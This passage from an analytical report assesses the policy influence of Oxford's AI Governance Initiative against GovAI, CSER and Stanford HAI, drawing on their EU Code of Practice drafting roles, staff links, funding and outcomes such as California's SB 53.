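The Pre-Summit label was probably not very exclusive. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), which AIGI names as one of its two partners for the dialogue, organised 22 pre-summit events of its own in six months. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists them all and summarises the recommendations that ORF hoped would feed into the summit's declaration, but it does not list the AIGI dialogue. ORF may have left out events that another organisation led. Still, if the dialogue had produced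 ideas that ORF thought important for the summit, this paper would have been a natural place to record them.

### Conflicts of interest

AIGI's access to both regulators and AI companies raises concerns about its independence. Allan Dafoe, Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, was a visiting fellow at AIGI in 2024, the year Ziosi began work on the Code. Joslyn Barnhart, also of Google DeepMind, had joined as a visiting fellow by March 2025, and Google later signed the Code. AIGI's funding raises a similar concern, since its technical programme depends on a large grant from a single philanthropic source.

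Nothing public suggests that any of them tried to influence Ziosi's drafting, but undue influence can occur without instructions. Researchers who regularly talk to a company's staff may come to see its objections as common sense, and a programme that needs its main funder to renew a grant has a reason to study the problems that funder cares about.

The drafting process gave companies more direct access to the people writing the Code. Companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while MediaLaws reports that only ten preselected participants could ask to speak at working group meetings.

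The AI Office said it held the workshops because the Code was addressed mainly to the companies. It promised to make the discussions transparent, such as by sharing minutes with all participants. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Technology businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the AI Act, but it declined, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Meta rejected the finished Code outright. This makes it harder to argue that the drafters simply wrote what the companies asked for, though it doesn't prove that they struck the right balance.

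The European AI Office required that the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence, and that they declare any direct or indirect interests related to the Code. They took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and were not paid for the role.

These rules protect reasonably well against personal gain, but they deal less well with an employer's connections. The AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations. The role was unpaid, so the drafters had to rely on other income, which in Ziosi's case presumably included her AIGI salary. AIGI names its visiting fellows' employers in its newsletters, so readers can see the connection with Google DeepMind. A published rule on whether such fellows may comment on a colleague's regulatory drafting would address the objection more directly.

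## Comparison with GovAI, CSER and Stanford HAI

Several other academic centres try to influence AI policy, and three of the best known have been doing it for longer than AIGI.

GovAI began at Oxford in 2016, left the university in 2021 and moved its main office to London in April 2025. It researches frontier AI policy and prepares people for jobs in governments, think tanks and AI companies.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. It studies anything that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including biological and environmental risks as well as AI, according to CSER's *About us*. It does some of its AI work through AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme it runs with another Cambridge centre.

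Stanford University launched its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in 2019 under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy. HAI supports AI research across the university, from medicine to law, and has much closer ties to American politicians than the British centres do.

| | AIGI | GovAI | CSER | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | 2023 | 2016 | 2012 | 2019 |
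| **Staff** | At least 7, plus affiliates (autumn 2025) | 40 full-time, including visiting posts (end of 2025) | At least 17 full-time (January 2025) | Gap |
| **Budget** | £4.25 million over four years for the technical programme (March 2025); total is a gap | $11.9 million spent (2025) | Gap | Gap |
| **Main policy audience** | UK, EU and UN bodies | UK, EU and US governments, and AI companies | UK Parliament and international bodies | US Congress and California |
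| **Training route** | Doctorates, with 7 new students (autumn 2025) | Three-month fellowships, with 81 fellows (2025), and one-year research posts | Research posts and visits | University courses and a boot camp for congressional staff |
| **Best-documented policy result** | Vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice (2024–25) | Vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice (2024–25) | Parliamentary group on future generations (before 2021) | California's frontier AI report and SB 53 (2025) |

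GovAI is much larger than AIGI. AIGI's main grant comes to about $1.35 million a year, and even if other income doubled that, GovAI would still have spent more than four times as much in 2025.

### GovAI's work on company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what precautions the companies would take. Suppose a company promises stronger security for any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. It still has to choose a test, decide what score counts as helping, and let someone check that it acted on the result. GovAI's researchers have written about all of these problems in papers on risk thresholds, how to grade safety frameworks, and outside reviews of whether companies follow them.

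This work clearly reached officials and companies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a November 2024 conference that GovAI held with the UK's AI Security Institute, where about 100 people from AI companies, universities and civil society discussed the frameworks. GovAI and the Institute also worked together on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. One of their papers sets out a "cyber inability" argument, in which a developer tests a model on tasks an attacker would need help with and argues from its failures that releasing it would add little risk. This argument works only while models are bad at hacking. Still, joint research with a government body is better evidence of access than a closed meeting.

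It is harder to show that anyone adopted GovAI's advice. GovAI says it gave companies feedback on their frameworks, but it doesn't name a company that changed one. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, before most of this research came out. GovAI may have improved the frameworks, but companies would have written them anyway.

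GovAI's advice to the US government is easier to check. Its researchers sent public comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including some on a draft guide to managing the misuse of AI models. Anyone can compare those comments with the next draft, but GovAI doesn't say which changes, if any, the agency made in response.

GovAI's other strong claim is that it supplies governments with staff. Former fellows from 2024 went to the UK's technology department, the EU AI Office and the US Department of Commerce, and GovAI also lists the US Senate and the AI Security Institute for 2025. It reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. By November 2025, Jade Leung, one of its early leaders, was the prime minister's AI adviser, the job de Zoete held before joining AIGI.

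But GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowship in 2025, more than 200 for each place, and people who get through such a selection would often have found good jobs without it. In GovAI's alumni survey, the average respondent thought the programme had sped up their career by a year. That is a guess, and alumni who liked the programme were probably more likely to answer. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

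### CSER's impact case study

Unlike AIGI, CSER has a formal account of its influence, with named evidence for each claim. The UK government periodically grades university research through the Research Excellence Framework, for which universities submit case studies of their effects outside academia. *Existential Risk* is the University of Cambridge's case study on CSER for the 2021 exercise. Cambridge wrote it and had money and reputation at stake, but had to list sources that could support it, including letters from outsiders.

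The clearest result is an all-party group of MPs and peers interested in future generations. A 2018 paper by a CSER affiliate and colleagues recommended such a group, CSER researchers set it up with parliamentarians, and CSER hosted its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without CSER's research. This evidence covers every stage from publication to a changed outcome, which is rare. However, all-party groups are informal and have no power over policy, and CSER was largely carrying out its own recommendation.

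John Bird, a member of the House of Lords, gave more independent support. He said that without CSER there would have been no campaign for a Future Generations Bill and no draft of one. A draft bill is far from a law, but few academic centres have a legislator willing to give them this kind of credit.

Other claims in the case study are weaker. Cambridge says that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, but the evidence it offers is a copy of the advice that CSER submitted, which does not show that the Commission used it. There is better evidence for the influence of CSER's best-known AI report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A House of Lords committee and a report from a programme led by US security agencies both cited it. Cambridge also credits *The Malicious Use* with OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing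 some results, but OpenAI staff helped write it, so the company may have needed little persuading.

CSER also gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on planning for extreme risks. Parliament published the submission, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, as *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, so there is a record of it independent of CSER. CSER notes that its founder, Rees, and one of its affiliates sat on the committee. Any agreement between the committee's report and CSER's evidence could have come from those two members rather than from the submission.

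All of this happened before AIGI existed. CSER's record on AI since 2024 is thinner, and its most prominent paper was a report that CSER's Haydn Belfield wrote with researchers from GovAI and elsewhere. GovAI lists the report among its own achievements. The University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* presents the report's argument that chips and data centres may be the best targets for AI policy.

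### HAI, the National AI Research Resource and California's SB 53

HAI's first big policy success concerned access to computing power. Few universities can afford the chips needed to train large models, so in 2020 HAI's directors campaigned for a national research cloud that would give academics computing power and data. Congress soon ordered a task force, which Li joined, to plan a National AI Research Resource. HAI published a blueprint in 2021, the task force delivered its plan in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later.

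HAI therefore had a public proposal, a seat on the official body and a government programme that closely resembled what it had asked for. A federal commission on AI and national security also recommended such a resource in 2020, so HAI was not the only source of the idea. Universities like Stanford stood to benefit from the resource, so HAI's campaign was partly ordinary lobbying for research funding.

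The California case is stronger and falls within AIGI's lifetime. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier AI, and asked three experts to recommend a better approach: Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended measures including more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

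Meanwhile Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In early 2025 it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the report, Wiener added requirements that large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and said the changes followed the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September, and its opening findings mention the expert group.

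This is very close to the strongest grade of evidence, and Wiener credited the report. The main doubt is what would have happened without it. SB 1047 had already contained safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so Wiener did not need experts to suggest them. The report probably mattered more because the governor had commissioned it, which made it awkward for him to veto a bill that followed its advice.

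HAI also shares the credit with Berkeley and Carnegie. Rishi Bommasani, a senior research scholar at HAI, claims on a personal website to be the lead author of the report "that led to the first US laws on frontier AI". The plural "laws" overstates the report's influence, because New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill a few days before the final report appeared.

### Who drafted the EU Code of Practice

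The Code of Practice allows a more direct comparison because one official body chose all 13 drafters at the same time. The table uses the Commission's list of 30 September 2024, as reprinted by IEU Monitoring. The third draft (Oliver and colleagues, March 2025) lists the same 13 names.

| Centre | Person and role | Subject of the working group |
|---|---|---|
| AIGI | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Identifying and assessing risks |
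| GovAI | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Companies' internal risk management |
| CSER | None | None |
| HAI | Marietje Schaake, chair | Companies' internal risk management |
| HAI | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Transparency and copyright |

HAI had the strongest representation of the four centres, with two drafters and the only chair. Bommasani's website also lists him as a "chair", but the Commission lists him as a vice-chair.

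This count requires some judgement. The Commission names GovAI only as Anderljung's former employer, although GovAI's annual reports show him as its director of policy and research at the time. Anka Reuel, another vice-chair, was a doctoral student at Stanford, but the Commission doesn't connect her with HAI. If she counted, Stanford would have three drafters, and Stanford and GovAI together would have supplied all three leaders of the group on internal risk management. Nitarshan Rajkumar isn't counted for AIGI, because he joined it later, or for CSER, because the Commission doesn't mention it.

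The Commission considered independence, gender balance and a spread of countries as well as expertise. Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the experts came from the EU, the US and Canada. People had to apply, so CSER's absence may only mean that nobody there applied. For a centre as small and new as AIGI, one place out of 13 is a very good result.

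### Why a ranking would be misleading

The centres are too closely connected for a ranking to mean much, although HAI could be placed first for its part in SB 53 and GovAI second for its alumni.

Many of AIGI's best papers are also GovAI's. GovAI's 2024 list includes *Governing Through the Cloud*, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* and *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, and its 2025 list includes a paper by Toby Ord on inference scaling. AIGI's two clearest citations in the International AI Safety Report are therefore to work that GovAI can also claim. GovAI also credits its researchers with introducing the concept of technical AI governance, the subject of AIGI's doctoral programme, though the first author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* was Reuel, at Stanford.

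The centres share people just as freely:

- Trager holds posts at both AIGI and GovAI, as GovAI's *Team* page confirms.
- AIGI's Ord sits on GovAI's five-member board. So does Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director.
- Fazl Barez had a research affiliation with CSER when he joined AIGI's staff, according to AIGI's *Spring Newsletter* (2025).
- Miro Plueckebaum, a programme specialist at GovAI, also helps AIGI with strategy and managing research.

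Researchers from GovAI and Cambridge also signed AIGI's memo on the AI summits.

AIGI and GovAI may both have claimed credit for the same post at the EU AI Office. AIGI lists Leonie Koessler's secondment there among its affiliates' achievements. GovAI says that one or more of its research scholars, whom it doesn't name, moved to the office in 2024. Koessler co-wrote four of the papers GovAI lists for that year, so she may well be among them.

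Self-reported figures aren't always reliable either. GovAI's report for 2025 gives the number of fellows as 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The difference hardly matters, but if a well-run organisation can give inconsistent counts of its fellows, its estimates of something as vague as influence deserve more caution.

AIGI's young age also makes the comparison harder. The National AI Research Resource took about four years to get from HAI's campaign to a pilot. At that pace, an idea AIGI proposed on the day it launched would reach a pilot in late 2027.

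### Where AIGI stands out

AIGI's most distinctive feature is its doctoral programme. Stanford students such as Reuel can also write a doctorate on technical AI governance, but AIGI has built a programme around the subject. GovAI has trained more people for less time. Its 81 fellows spent three months each, or about 20 years in total. AIGI's seven students will get at least as much training in total if each stays for three years. GovAI can fill vacancies quickly, while AIGI's approach suits jobs such as designing tests for data centres, which a newcomer can't learn in three months. GovAI has the clearer record so far because its alumni are already in government.

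AIGI also works more with UN bodies than GovAI, whose international secondments have gone to the OECD. Besides working with the ITU, AIGI sent its senior adviser Sam Daws to the UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024 to speak about making countries' approaches to AI compatible. But HAI's Schaake has held a more senior UN role. The Commission's list describes her as a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that advised the Secretary-General on global AI governance.

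AIGI's links with Chinese institutions are harder to match. It published a report on AI safety as a global public good with Tsinghua University, the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI and Carnegie, and presented it in Paris during the 2025 summit. Another report compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find safety topics that the two countries could discuss without raising their worst disputes. GovAI's main reported activity on China in 2025 was a London roundtable on topics including whether Britain could mediate between Washington and Beijing.

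In July 2025 AIGI and its partners held a workshop in Shanghai for British, American and Chinese experts. According to AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter* (2025), the experts discussed how to spot an emerging AI disaster, warn other countries and respond to it together. Governments that distrust each other may find it easier to let academics start such a conversation. AIGI does not report that any government has set up a warning system or hotline as a result.
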